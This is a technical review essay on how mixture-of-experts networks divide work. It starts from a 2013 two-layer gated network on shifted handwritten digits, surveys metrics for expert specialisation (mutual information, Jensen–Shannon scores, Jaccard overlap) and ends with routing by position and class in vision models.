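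The rule makes the experts share the work about equally but doesn't specify how they divide it. It also allows short-term imbalance, because it counts over the whole of training. An expert could take ten digits in a row from the upper left without a penalty, as long as its total stayed within the margin. Shazeer and colleagues later balanced the experts within each batch instead. They summed each expert's gate weights over the batch and penalised the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of those sums divided by their mean). The experiments on micro-batches showed that balancing over a small set of examples can suppress specialisation in language models. The 2013 rule's much broader count may have helped the experts to specialise.

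After this first stage, Eigen and colleagues removed the constraint and trained the network further, so that training could shift the gates away from the balanced division if it had been reducing accuracy.

### What the gates did with the digits

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers enlarged the canvas to 36 × 36 pixels, then shifted each digit at random by up to four pixels horizontally and four vertically. That gives nine possible shifts along each axis, or 81 possible positions.

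They then averaged each expert's gate weight over all the images at each position, and separately over all the images of each digit. The first layer's weights varied strongly with position, and each of the four experts dominated in its own part of the 9 × 9 grid. The same weights were close to uniform when averaged by digit. The second layer's weights varied strongly between digits but hardly at all between positions. By the definitions used here, the first layer had location-based experts and the second had class-based ones.

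For each of the 16 pairs, Eigen and colleagues also displayed the nine test images with the highest gate weights. The location of the digits changed with the first-layer expert, and their class changed with the second-layer expert. Digits that are easy to confuse, such as 3 and 5, tended to share a second-layer expert. This makes sense if the expert helps tell similar shapes apart, but a person might not group them this way. In their 2021 workshop paper, *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, Krishnamurthy and Watkins designed a sensible division of the digits by hand and deliberately kept easily confused digits in separate groups.

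The averages could miss a gate that responds to combinations of position and class. Suppose a gate sends an expert every 3 on the left and every 5 on the right, but no 3 on the right or 5 on the left. If the two digits are equally common everywhere, the expert's average weight is one half at every position and for both digits. Both maps are flat, although position and class together completely determine the gate's choice. The second layer's class map was far from flat, so this kind of dependence cannot fully explain that layer's gating, but a milder form would not show up in either map. The displayed examples are evidence against a strong form, because each second-layer expert had similar digits in all four location groups. However, those examples are the most extreme cases, and at nine images for each of 16 pairs, they include at most 144 of the 10,000 test images.

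The data also made the result unusually easy to see because the researchers chose each image's shift without regard to its digit. Every digit was equally likely to appear at every position, so a preference for a position could not result from a preference for a digit. Photographs lack this independence. Ships tend to be low in the frame, so a gate that favoured the bottom of the picture would also appear to favour ships.

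The same design limits what the experiment could find. Handwritten digits also differ in slant, stroke thickness and style, and a gate could use any of these, but the researchers plotted only the two factors they had in mind, position and class. The maps show that position matters a great deal in one layer and class in the other, but they would look much the same if the second gate also separated thick strokes from thin ones within each digit, for example.

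### A readable division with no clear gain in accuracy

Eigen and colleagues tested whether the second mixture helped by training comparison networks that kept the four experts in the first layer but had only one in the second. They did this for four sizes of network. The last two columns below give the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

| Units in each first-layer expert | Units in each second-layer expert | Hidden units in first and second gates | Error with one second-layer expert | Error with four second-layer experts |
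|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50, 50 | 1.33% | 1.42% |
| 100 | 20 | 50, 50 | 1.58% | 1.50% |
| 100 | 20 | 50, 20 | 1.41% | 1.39% |
| 50 | 20 | 20, 20 | 1.63% | 1.77% |

The mixture did worse at two sizes and slightly better at the other two. If each of the 10,000 test images counts once, the differences are 9, 8, 2 and 14 images. A count of about 140 errors would typically vary by around 12 in either direction by chance, so these gaps are little evidence that the mixture is better or worse.

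The two middle rows give a rough idea of how much results varied between runs. A network with a single second-layer expert doesn't need a second gate, so the comparison networks in those rows appear to have had the same design. But their errors differ by 0.17 percentage points, which is more than any gap between a mixture and its comparison network.

Eigen and colleagues attribute the mixture's poor results at two of the sizes to overfitting, meaning that it fitted the training images better than new ones. They also tried passing the outputs of all four second-layer experts to the final layer side by side, without a gate to blend them. This version gave the final layer four times as many inputs and did better than the mixture at every size. An ordinary network with the same total number of parameters did about as well as the mixture.

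All four comparisons concern the second layer, where the division was by class. The evidence on the first layer comes from a network with only one layer of experts, which worked directly on the pixels. A single expert of 100 units misclassified 2.86% of the test images, while a mixture of four such experts misclassified 1.72%. The gate may not explain this improvement, because the mixture had about four times as many expert parameters, and four experts side by side without a gate did about equally well. The paper also did not map how the one-layer mixture divided its images, so the gain cannot safely be attributed to a division by position.

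### The same design on speech

The researchers also trained a network on about a million short samples of American English speech. Each sample consisted of 11 snapshots taken 10 milliseconds apart, and each snapshot recorded the strength of the sound in 40 frequency bands. The network had to identify which of 40 speech sounds the sample contained. It had four experts in the first layer and 16 in the second, which makes 64 pairs.

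The gates used many different pairs of first-layer and second-layer experts. A high weight on a particular first-layer expert gave little indication of which second-layer expert would have a high weight, so the two layers evidently divided the inputs differently. Here too, the mixture fitted the training data better than a network with a single second-layer expert, but all the versions did about equally well on the test data.

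But the speech experts were harder to name than the digit experts. Eigen and colleagues displayed the samples with the highest gate weights for some of the pairs and judged that each pair handled a distinct part of the data, though they conceded that the parts were less interpretable. The speech result is in some ways more informative than the digit result, because it suggests that a stacked mixture may reliably produce two different divisions, and that whether people can describe them depends on the data. The researchers had put two nameable factors into the digit images. Speech samples vary by speaker, pitch, volume, neighbouring sounds and much else, and a division that cuts across several of these is hard to name.

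### Why position first and class second?

The paper reports the order but does not test any explanation for it. Several explanations are plausible, and some later research on how networks learn is relevant to them.

Position is easy to compute from pixels. The average horizontal position of the ink is the sum of each pixel's brightness times its horizontal coordinate, divided by the total brightness. No formula this simple separates a 3 from a 5 when both can appear anywhere in the image. The "where" task that Jacobs and Jordan used in 1990 was easier than the "what" task for a similar reason.

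Networks tend to learn easy features early. In one experiment from *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a simple classifier could recover an easy feature from an untrained network about 75% of the time, against 50% by chance, but could not recover a harder one. The network then learned the easy feature first. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to output two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The network eventually got both right on every test case, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

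A first-layer gate with random initial parameters would probably respond to position before it could respond to class, and the feedback loop between gate and experts could then make that preference persist. But neither study involved mixtures of experts, and Lampinen and colleagues note that some combinations of architecture, training method and task weaken or reverse the bias. Their network also had to output both features, whereas the 2013 network never had to output position. Since the researchers chose the shifts at random, position did not help identify the digit.

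So the ease of detecting position doesn't fully explain why the gate uses it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes the gate in a mixture as choosing experts by how well they discriminate on each example, relative to one another, and contrasts this with grouping inputs that look alike. On that view, a feature that stands out is a good basis for dividing inputs only if the division makes the experts more useful.

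The 2013 network trained on blended outputs, so its gates followed a slightly different rule. If z is a layer's blended output, C the loss and sᵢ the gate's score for expert i, then

∂C/∂sᵢ = gᵢ (Eᵢ − z) · ∂C/∂z

Training raises an expert's score when moving the blend towards that expert's output would reduce the loss. This can happen even when the expert's output would be wrong by itself.

Position could well satisfy this condition. A first-layer expert works like a set of templates laid over the canvas. A template that matches an upright stroke in one place will miss the same stroke eight pixels to the right, and two copies of a digit could be that far apart. An expert that handles every position therefore needs separate templates for many places, while one that handles a quarter of the positions can use more of its templates for different shapes. The gate then divides inputs by position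 because position changes how the network has to recognise a digit, even though it doesn't change which digit it is.

The proof by Chen and colleagues shows that this kind of division can arise, since the gate in their theorem learns to recognise clusters that are unrelated to the correct answer. It does not predict a division by position in particular, because each signal in their data can be in any patch.

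If gates always divided inputs by the easiest feature, both gates should have divided by position, but the second divided by class. The first layer may remove position from its output. If each location expert learns the same shapes, such as "loop at the top" or "stroke at the bottom", in its own part of the canvas, the blended output z₁ would be similar wherever the digit was. The second gate would then have little besides class and handwriting style to use.

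The near-uniform second-layer map by position fits this account, but it would look the same if z₁ still carried the position and the gate ignored it. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by training a simple classifier to predict the shift from z₁. If the classifier failed, the first layer must have removed the information, at least in any easily readable form. Something else must be steering the second gate towards class if the classifier succeeded. The obvious candidate is the second layer's place in the network. It is one linear step from the ten class scores, so errors about class reach its gate almost directly. The two effects could also work together.

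These results don't show that early layers generally handle position and later layers handle class. The experiment covered only two layers of experts, and in large image models the gate usually routes patches rather than whole images, so position means something different there.

### Later experiments with digits

More than a decade later, there appears to be no published replication of the two-layer experiment, with or without changes. In its most direct successor, Shazeer and colleagues credit the 2013 paper with the idea of using mixtures, each with its own gate, as parts of a deep network. They also ran only a few experts per input, which Eigen and colleagues had said was necessary to save computation. But they worked on language and translation and did not follow up the finding from the shifted digits.

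Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023) ran the closest later test in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*. They trained a single-layer mixture of five experts on 10,000 MNIST digits and expected that each expert might take two of the ten classes, but the gate used only three experts. When they mixed digits with pictures of clothing, one expert received some of both. The earlier workshop paper reports the same kind of failure, with a single expert handling sandals and the digit 4.

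This is consistent with the 2013 result, because the two setups differed. The digits were not shifted, so the gate had no comparable variation in position to exploit, and the network had no second layer and no constraint to keep the experts in use. But it shows that a gate does not automatically divide handwritten digits by class. The 2013 division by class may have required the balancing rule, the second layer or both, and nobody has tested this by removing them one at a time.

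Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested whether a more readable division would have worked better. They trained five experts on one pair of digits each, froze them and trained a gate to choose among them, which it learned to do correctly. They then froze that gate and trained five new experts under it. Over five runs, the average test error was 8%, compared with 12% under a gate that had learned its own division. With clothing included, the errors were 10% and 15%. Some or all of the improvement may come from using more experts rather than from the more readable division, because the imposed division used all five experts and the gate's own division of the digits used three.

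The results also depend on the training method. Krishnamurthy and Watkins tested mixtures of two experts on an artificial problem with six well-separated groups of points. Mixtures trained on their blended output divided the groups cleanly in repeated runs, while three other training methods did not consistently produce clean divisions. One of those three scored each expert separately, the change Jacobs and colleagues had introduced to encourage specialisation. The 2013 network was trained on its blended output, so this finding mildly supports its result, though the artificial problem was much simpler than recognising digits.

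Divisions by class seem to be looser with photographs. *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023) examined mixtures of five and 20 experts on tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The researchers recorded which expert had the lowest error on each training image, a measure of the experts' ability rather than the gate's choices. The experts specialised in subsets of the data, and none was idle, but many classes were split among several experts.

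### What the 2013 paper did not measure

Eigen and colleagues show the gate weights as coloured maps but give no number for how selective the experts were. The maps show that the first layer depends much more on position than on class, but not how much more, or how the digits compare with the speech data. Such numbers are not difficult to compute. Chen and colleagues' dispatch entropy would work with positions or digits in place of their clusters, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured how much the choice of expert and the class reveal about each other.

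The paper also gives no results for repeated training from different random starting values. Early accidents can decide how a mixture divides its inputs, and which region each expert took must have been partly accidental. Repeated runs would show whether position always ended up in the first layer and class in the second, or whether some networks divided by class twice, or by stroke thickness. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, ran their artificial-data experiments ten times, and the spread in dispatch entropy among their nonlinear mixtures was small compared with the difference between the nonlinear and linear ones.

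Finally, the researchers did not remove any experts from a trained network. The networks with one second-layer expert are not a substitute for this test, because they were trained that way from the start and could adapt. If each first-layer expert processes the digits in its own region, switching off the upper-left expert should cause errors mainly on digits there, whatever the digit. Switching off a second-layer expert used mainly for 3s and 5s should cause errors mainly on those digits, wherever they are. If the errors were instead spread evenly over all images, the maps would be right about which experts the gates choose but wrong about what those experts do.

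## Measuring specialisation from the gate's choices

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure a division of labour, and most are calculated from which experts the gate chose for which inputs. These measures concern only routing specialisation, and they can be misleading even about that.

### Tables of gate weights

The simplest summary, used for the 2013 maps, is a table of average gate weights with a column for each expert and a row for each class or position. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used counts instead of averages, recording which expert the gate chose for each of 2,000 test digits. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) presents tables of probabilities in which most experts are strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts are associated with a wider range.

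An average doesn't show how decisive the gate was. An average of 0.5 may mean that the gate splits every image evenly between two experts or sends half the images entirely to each. Krishnamurthy and colleagues separate these cases with entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when two options are equally likely. They compute the entropy of the gate's weights on each image and average the results to get Hₛ. They also average the weights first and compute the entropy of that average, Hᵤ. Both gates have an Hᵤ of 1, but Hₛ is 1 for the gate that splits every image and 0 for the gate that sends each image to a single expert. The difference Hᵤ − Hₛ measures how much the weights vary from image to image for any reason, and it is an upper limit on how much information the choice of expert can carry about class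 or location.

When class frequencies are uneven, the same gate can look selective or unselective depending on how its choices are tabulated. Suppose an expert receives 80% of ship images and 10% of all other images, and ships make up 1% of the data. Only about 7% of the images the expert receives are then ships. It looks like a ship expert in a table showing where each class is sent, but like a generalist in a table showing the mix of classes each expert receives.

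Rearranging a heatmap so that the bright cells lie along the diagonal can produce a pattern from noise, even though expert numbers are arbitrary and any order is allowed. If a gate sends each of ten experts 100 random inputs from ten equally common classes, an expert's most common class will typically supply about 15 of them, compared with an average of 10 per class. Sorting the experts by their most common class lines up these chance peaks. A fair plot would choose the order using half the data and display the other half.

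### What the expert reveals about the class

Mutual information condenses such a table into one number. For the choice of expert E and the class Y, it is

I(E; Y) = H(E) + H(Y) − H(E, Y)

where H(E) and H(Y) are the entropies of the experts and classes, and H(E, Y) is the entropy of their combinations. The result is the number of bits by which knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the expert. It is zero if the two are independent, and also if the gate has collapsed onto one expert, since H(E) is then zero. Replacing Y with the location L gives I(E; L).

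The measure cannot distinguish a preference for a class from a preference for a feature correlated with that class. Suppose 1,000 images show cats and dogs in equal numbers, with cats usually on one side of the image and dogs usually on the other. The measure cannot show whether the gate chooses an expert by class or by location.

| | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 450 | 50 |
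| Dogs | 50 | 450 |

The gate sends everything on the left to expert 1 and everything on the right to expert 2. Expert 1 receives 450 cats and 50 dogs, and expert 2 receives 50 cats and 450 dogs. H(E) and H(Y) are both 1 bit and H(E, Y) is 1.47 bits, so the mutual information between expert and class is 0.53 bits. That is more than half of the maximum of 1 bit, although the gate routes by location alone.

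The remedy is to compare expert and class among images at the same location. The conditional mutual information is

I(E; Y | L) = H(E | L) − H(E | Y, L)

where H(E | L) is the uncertainty about the expert that remains when the location is known, and H(E | Y, L) is what remains when both location and class are known. In the example, the location settles the choice of expert, so both terms are zero and the conditional measure is zero. Swapping Y and L gives the version for location with class held fixed. The table below applies all four measures to the same 1,000 images under three gates. The last gate sends cats on the left and dogs on the right to expert 1, and everything else to expert 2.

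| How the gate divides the images | I(E; Y) | I(E; L) | I(E; Y \| L) | I(E; L \| Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By side | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.47 |
| By animal | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| By combination of side and animal | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The conditional measures detect the gate that uses combinations of class and position, which separate maps of class and position miss. But the conditional measure for class is 0.47 both for this gate and for the gate that divides by animal alone, so the unconditional measure is also needed to tell them apart.

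When location is fixed, a gate that divides purely by animal scores only 0.47, because location already reveals most of the information about which animal is shown. If every cat were on the left and every dog on the right, both conditional measures would be zero for any gate, and no statistic could separate location from animal. Separating them would require showing the network cats on the right, as the random shifts in the 2013 experiment did from the start. Conditioning also removes only the factors that the analyst has recorded. If the cats were darker than the dogs and the gate sorted by brightness, expert and class would still share information among images at the same location.

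Class frequency affects this measure too. Suppose the gate still divides by side and each animal appears on its usual side as often as before, but only one image in ten shows a cat. The mutual information between expert and class falls from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. Dividing it by the entropy of the classes removes most of the difference, giving 0.53 and 0.45.

The mutual information between expert use and task type can be very small. *Elastic MoE* (2025) reports it for school mathematics, common sense and programming. A standard mixture scored 0.047. Training its experts in more varied combinations raised the score to 0.060, and adding a loss on the gate raised it to 0.063. The first increase is 27.5%, but even the highest score is less than 6% of the maximum if the three tasks count equally. Low scores are not surprising, since commas and words like "the" occur in every task and routing them differently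 by task may bring no benefit. The tasks also differ in format, so some of the mutual information may reflect layout rather than subject.

Small samples bias estimates of mutual information upwards, because chance makes the counts uneven. If 10,000 inputs from ten classes were each sent to one of 64 experts at random, the estimate would average about 0.04 bits, although the true value is zero. Shuffling the class labels many times and recomputing the estimate each time shows how large a value chance alone produces.

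### One expert against the layer average

Mutual information gives one number for a whole layer, in which a few highly selective experts may disappear among many that are not. Herbst and colleagues score each expert in a language model separately. They group the vocabulary into k clusters of related tokens, such as three-digit numbers or words about bees, and repeat the analysis with k from 10 to 5,000. Let Pᵢ(c) be the share of expert i's tokens that belong to cluster c, Q(c) the average of those shares over all the experts in the layer, and M(c) the midpoint between Pᵢ(c) and Q(c). The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert and the average:

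Sᵢ = ½ Σ Pᵢ(c) log₂[Pᵢ(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂[Q(c)/M(c)]

with both sums running over the clusters. A score of 0 means that the expert receives the same mixture of tokens as the average expert, and a score of 1 means that the two distributions have no cluster in common.

The score cannot reach 1, because each expert is part of the average. If one of two experts receives only cats and the other only dogs, each scores 0.31, the maximum for a two-expert layer. An expert that receives 90% cats, as in the example above, scores 0.15. With 64 experts, the maximum is 0.94, so scores from layers with different numbers of experts are hard to compare directly. The average also counts every expert equally, however many tokens each receives, so it can differ from the mixture of tokens in the text.

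Chance also matters here, especially for rarely used experts and small clusters. Herbst and colleagues correct for it by simulating an expert that receives as many tokens as the real one, drawn at random according to the layer average. They subtract the average score of such an expert from the real expert's score. With 5,000 equally common clusters, a random expert would score roughly 0.1 after 10,000 tokens and 0.01 after 100,000. With ten clusters, it would score less than 0.001 in either case. Without the correction, using finer clusters would make experts seem more specialised. The size of the correction matters because some of the experts that the paper describes in detail score below 0.1 on their inputs.

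The random expert draws each token independently, but real text comes in documents. A single article about beekeeping may supply hundreds of tokens about bees, so the mix of tokens varies more between samples of 10,000 drawn from a few articles than between samples of 10,000 independent draws. The correction is probably too small in such cases, and drawing whole documents at random would be a stricter comparison. Each token also belongs to the same cluster in every context, so an expert that received "bank" only in texts about rivers would get no credit for separating the word's meanings.

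### Overlap between sets of experts

Another approach lists the experts that the gate uses most for each class or subject and compares the lists. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) applies it to small photographs. An expert counts as active for an image if the gate sends it a set minimum number of the image's patches, and it goes on a class's list if it is active for at least 60% of the images in that class. This cut-off discards detail, because an expert active for 61% of cat images and 59% of dog images appears only on the cat list.

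The similarity expected by chance also depends on the length of the lists. Two random lists of eight experts out of 64 share one expert on average, for a similarity of about 0.07. Two random lists of 32 share 16, for a similarity of about 0.33. A similarity of 0.3 is thus well above chance for lists of eight, but not for lists of 32. Some classes also use experts that many other classes use. The same paper therefore computes a corrected score, which is positive only if two classes share more experts with each other than they typically share with the rest.

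Language models may need this kind of correction even more. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that the gate uses in every domain. This group mainly supports syntax and the structure of reasoning, while other experts handle domain knowledge. Suppose two subjects each use eight experts, five of which belong to such a group. Their similarity is 5/11, or 0.45, even though they share none of their remaining experts. The overall figure understates how sharply the gate separates the subjects outside the common group.

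A comparison can also show that a high figure means little. Wang and colleagues found that expert use overlapped by about 60% when different models answered the same mathematics question, but the overlap was no lower for entirely different questions. The 60% is therefore little evidence that expert use reflects what a question requires. Comparisons between models also require a way to match their experts, because expert 12 in one model has no natural counterpart in a separately trained model.

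Some measures use the full frequencies instead of lists. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares five large models on nine collections of text. Its routing specialisation score measures how far the gate departs from using all experts equally within one collection. Its domain isolation score is one minus the average similarity between that collection's pattern of expert use and the patterns for the others. On medical text, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.90 for routing specialisation and 0.57 for domain isolation, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 on both.

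The first score can be high without any specialisation by subject. A gate that used the same few experts for all text would depart strongly from equal use in every collection, but its isolation score would be zero. Isolation is closer to what people usually mean by specialisation, but it depends on which collections the analyst includes. Two of the nine collections are medical, and their scores are almost identical. If the gate uses nearly the same experts for both, removing one collection would raise the other's isolation in the Qwen3 model from 0.57 to about 0.65 without any change to the model.

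### Who chooses the categories

All these measures need categories, and a gate can be highly selective in ways that the categories do not capture. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes experts that handle pencils at different orientations and cats drawn in different styles. A table by class would show several experts sharing the pencils, which would make those experts look interchangeable. Conversely, one expert can combine similar shapes from several classes.

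Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, object to counting expert choices in texts with subject labels because the labels fix the possible answers in advance and are usually coarse. In the model they studied, they found separate experts, not necessarily in the same layer, for geometry and for arithmetic and polynomials. The single label "mathematics" would hide this division.

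Herbst and colleagues avoid subject labels by clustering the model's own vocabulary, but they still have to choose the number of clusters. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2026) introduced the Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how far experts specialise by meaning, using features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of many features, with only a few active at a time. People can often interpret these features.

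The index does not rise steadily during training or keep rising as the model gets better at predicting text. The paper suggests there may be a best degree of specialisation, in which case a higher score is not always an improvement. An index of this kind is also limited by the autoencoder. A larger autoencoder might split one feature for programming into several for individual languages, which could change the score even if the gate stayed the same. The index would also miss any division of labour based on something the features don't represent.

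### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows how a language model ought to divide its text, so these scores have no true value to be checked against, but artificial data can provide one. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated examples containing two random numbers and a label that named one of several rules. Each rule used a different weighted sum of the two numbers. They gave each mixture exactly as many experts as there were rules, so the right division was one expert per rule. They also adapted the problem to attention and to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. They varied the number of rules from 2 to 32 and trained about 20,000 models in all.

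The researchers compared four designs. The first was a single network. The second was an ordinary learned mixture, in which each expert computed its own gate score from the numbers and the rule label together. The third had a gate that received only the label. In the fourth, the researchers set the gate to the correct expert for each rule.

They measured collapse separately from specialisation. With R equally common rules and p(m) for the share of use that goes to expert m, their worst-case measure of collapse is

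C = 1 − R · min p(m)

which is 0 if all the experts get equal use and 1 if any expert gets none. A companion measure averages the underuse over all experts. For specialisation, they used an inverted form of mutual information between expert and rule:

S = 1 − I(expert; rule) / log R

Lower values are better for both. A gate that spreads every input evenly over the experts has C = 0 and S = 1, so there is no collapse but also no specialisation. In one of their illustrations, a mixture with four rules gives one rule each to two experts and two rules to a third, and never uses the fourth expert. If the gate is fully decisive, C is 1 and S is only 0.25. The mutual information makes this division look fairly good, although one expert is unused and another handles two rules.

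Another measure, alignment, directly tests whether each rule has its own expert. It takes the table of expert use for each rule, finds the closest table in which every rule has its own expert, and measures the distance between them. The result doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered, which solves the problem of reordered heatmaps. The adaptation measure tests whether expert use changes to match changes in how common the rules are. But it pairs rules with experts only by sorting both by frequency, so an expert could get credit for matching the frequency of a rule it doesn't handle.

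The mixtures with the correct gate usually performed best, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. The learned mixtures generally beat the single networks, but often by a small margin. With only a few rules, the single networks were sometimes better. Learned gates divided the rules better than random gates but were still far from the ideal division. Both collapse and specialisation got worse as rules were added. Giving the gate only the rule label helped somewhat. With enough capacity, all of the learned mixtures could have represented the ideal division, so the failure was in training.

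This seems to conflict with the experiment by Chen and colleagues in which eight nonlinear experts separated four clusters almost perfectly. But those experts outnumbered the clusters, so two could share a cluster without leaving another uncovered. With exactly as many experts as rules, two experts sharing a rule would leave another to handle two. Mittal and colleagues also trained their models with generic, untuned settings and named load balancing as a possible remedy. Their results show that ordinary training often fails to find the right division, but not that this failure is unavoidable.

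The method in Park and Park's *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) adds experts when the existing ones cannot cover the variety of meanings in the data. In a controlled artificial test, it reliably settled on a number of experts that balanced efficiency and performance, and the experts became more distinct. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), small networks organised their experts around coherent groups of artificial features when the initial parameters favoured this.

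Real text can also have a known division if its categories are easy to separate. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, including German, Thai and Arabic. The models had 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, do not belong to any one language, so the researchers trained a classifier to identify each token's language and counted a token as language-specific only if the classifier was correct and confident.

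They then built a reference gate that sent these tokens to the experts assigned to their language and learned where to send the rest. It worked best when about half of the tokens counted as language-specific, and it then had a lower prediction error than any learned gate they tested. Forcing every token to its language's experts gave the worst results. Complete separation therefore hurt performance even on data chosen to be separable, which is a reason not to aim for the highest possible specialisation score.

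Two measures summarise a learned gate in this test. For routing purity, the researchers find the share of each expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, then average the shares over the experts. Random routing would score about one eighth. Utilisation is

U = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/N)

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and N is the number of experts. It reaches 1 only when all experts get equal use. Purity needs this companion, because an expert that received three tokens, all in Thai, would have perfect purity.

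Falke and colleagues compared 98 ways of balancing the load. When they balanced within single sequences, raising purity lowered utilisation. Balancing over more sequences kept both high, which agrees with the earlier experiments on global batches, and the choice of balancing method mattered much less. Models with a better combination of the two also predicted the multilingual text better. When they trained the same 98 designs on an ordinary mixture of training text, prediction error did not show the same differences, so a small model's general performance is a poor substitute for measuring its routing.

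The test is deliberately easy. Scripts differ so much that a gate can usually identify the language from the token alone, and purity covers only tokens that were easy for the classifier. A gate that separates Thai from Arabic may still not be able to separate law from medicine within one language.

### Separate parts without separate functions

A network can also have clearly separate parts that do not divide the work. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) studied this in networks with two modules and no learned gate. Each module received its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. A specialised module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

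The researchers controlled how separate the modules were by varying p, the fraction of possible connections between them that existed. The standard measure of structural modularity for this network is

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which ranges from 0 for fully connected modules to 0.5 for modules with no connections between them. They measured function in three ways. They trained a classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity, they switched off a module and recorded the loss in performance, and they tested whether a module's activity stayed similar when only the other digit changed.

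All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4. In an earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), two of its three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections remaining. There, the researchers read each module's activity through a bottleneck of five neurons, too narrow to carry much of the original image, because a classifier with access to the full activity could recognise the digits well even if the module's internal connections were random and untrained.

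Béna and Goodman found that specialisation was stronger when the modules were small and had few connections between them. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised only when one module was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Correlated inputs removed the reason to specialise, because a module that recognised its own digit already had a good deal of information about the other. In the cat and dog example, correlation instead made it hard to measure what a gate was doing.

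These modules differ from the experts in a mixture, which usually have no direct connections to each other within a layer and depend on a gate for their inputs. Competition for inputs may produce roles that separating the modules does not. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes groups of neurons that compete for inputs during training. The groups' activity became correlated with particular classes, with almost no loss of accuracy.

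Even with a known answer, a measure can miss a real division of labour. In some of Béna and Goodman's networks, each module produced its own answer and the network used the more confident one. Often one module ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. The measures rated the deciding module as poorly specialised because it needed information about both digits. They were meant to detect a different division of labour from the one that had developed.

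## Position and class across the layers of image models

The 2013 network divided inputs by position at its first gate and by class at its second, but it had only those two gates, so the order could be an accident of one small experiment. Larger image models have up to two dozen gates in a row, and researchers have studied how some of them divide inputs by position and class. Divisions by class usually appear in the late layers. Divisions by position are less regular. They appear early in the best-known model but in the last layer of another, and several designs gave the gate almost no way to detect position.

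### Early and late gates in V-MoE

The most direct comparison with the 2013 network is V-MoE, a family of image classifiers that Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021). They adapted the Vision Transformer, which processes the patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. In every second block, they replaced the usual feed-forward part with a mixture of 32 experts, and the gate chose two experts for each patch. They trained the models on about 305 million labelled photographs and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

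The gate maps come from a model with 7.2 billion parameters. The paper's appendix text gives the number of mixture layers as 24, but a figure caption gives it as 16. The caption is right, because this model has 32 blocks with a mixture in every second one. Twenty-four would fit the largest model in the paper, which has 48 blocks.

For each layer, Riquelme and colleagues averaged the weight that each expert received across all image patches in a class. In the last few layers, the weights depended strongly on class, and each expert mainly served a small set of classes. The early layers showed no such pattern. The pattern looked similar before the model was fine-tuned on ImageNet's categories, so fine-tuning did not create the link to class.

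These averages include every patch in an image, so the grass behind a dog counts as "dog". By the last layers, attention could have passed information from the dog to the grass, so the gate may send both to a dog expert, or it may send only the dog's patches there. Either could produce a strong link between expert and class. The maps also don't show which classes share an expert, so a reader can't tell whether each set would have an obvious name.

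The researchers made the same kind of map for 730 patch positions. The images were 384 pixels wide and the patches 14, which gives a 27 × 27 grid of 729 patches. The remaining position is presumably for an extra learned token that the model can add to the patches and that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. In the first few mixture layers, the gates tended to distribute patches by position.

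This looks like the order in the 2013 network, but position was easier for the Vision Transformer's gates to use. The 2013 gate had to compute a digit's position from the pixels, whereas a Vision Transformer adds a vector for its grid position to every patch before the first block. Dividing patches by position may also suit the load-balancing loss. Every image has exactly one patch at each position, so a gate that divides them this way can give each expert a fixed share of every batch, whatever the photographs show, which a division by class does not guarantee. Riquelme and colleagues did not test whether this influenced their gates.

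They suggest that the early gates may not be responding to position itself. Patches in similar positions often look alike, since corners tend to show background and the centre tends to show the main object. A gate that sorted patches only by appearance would therefore produce a pattern by position, even though its experts were not location-based. The random shifts in the 2013 experiment avoided this problem.

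Two interventions would help to separate the explanations:

- **Swap the position vectors.** Take a patch of sky at the top of a photograph and a patch of grass at the bottom, and exchange their position vectors without touching the pixels. If the gate responds to position, the patches should exchange experts. If it responds to appearance, they should keep them.
- **Shift the photograph.** Move the whole picture by several patches, so that the same piece of sky falls elsewhere in the grid. A gate that responds to appearance should send it to the same expert as before.

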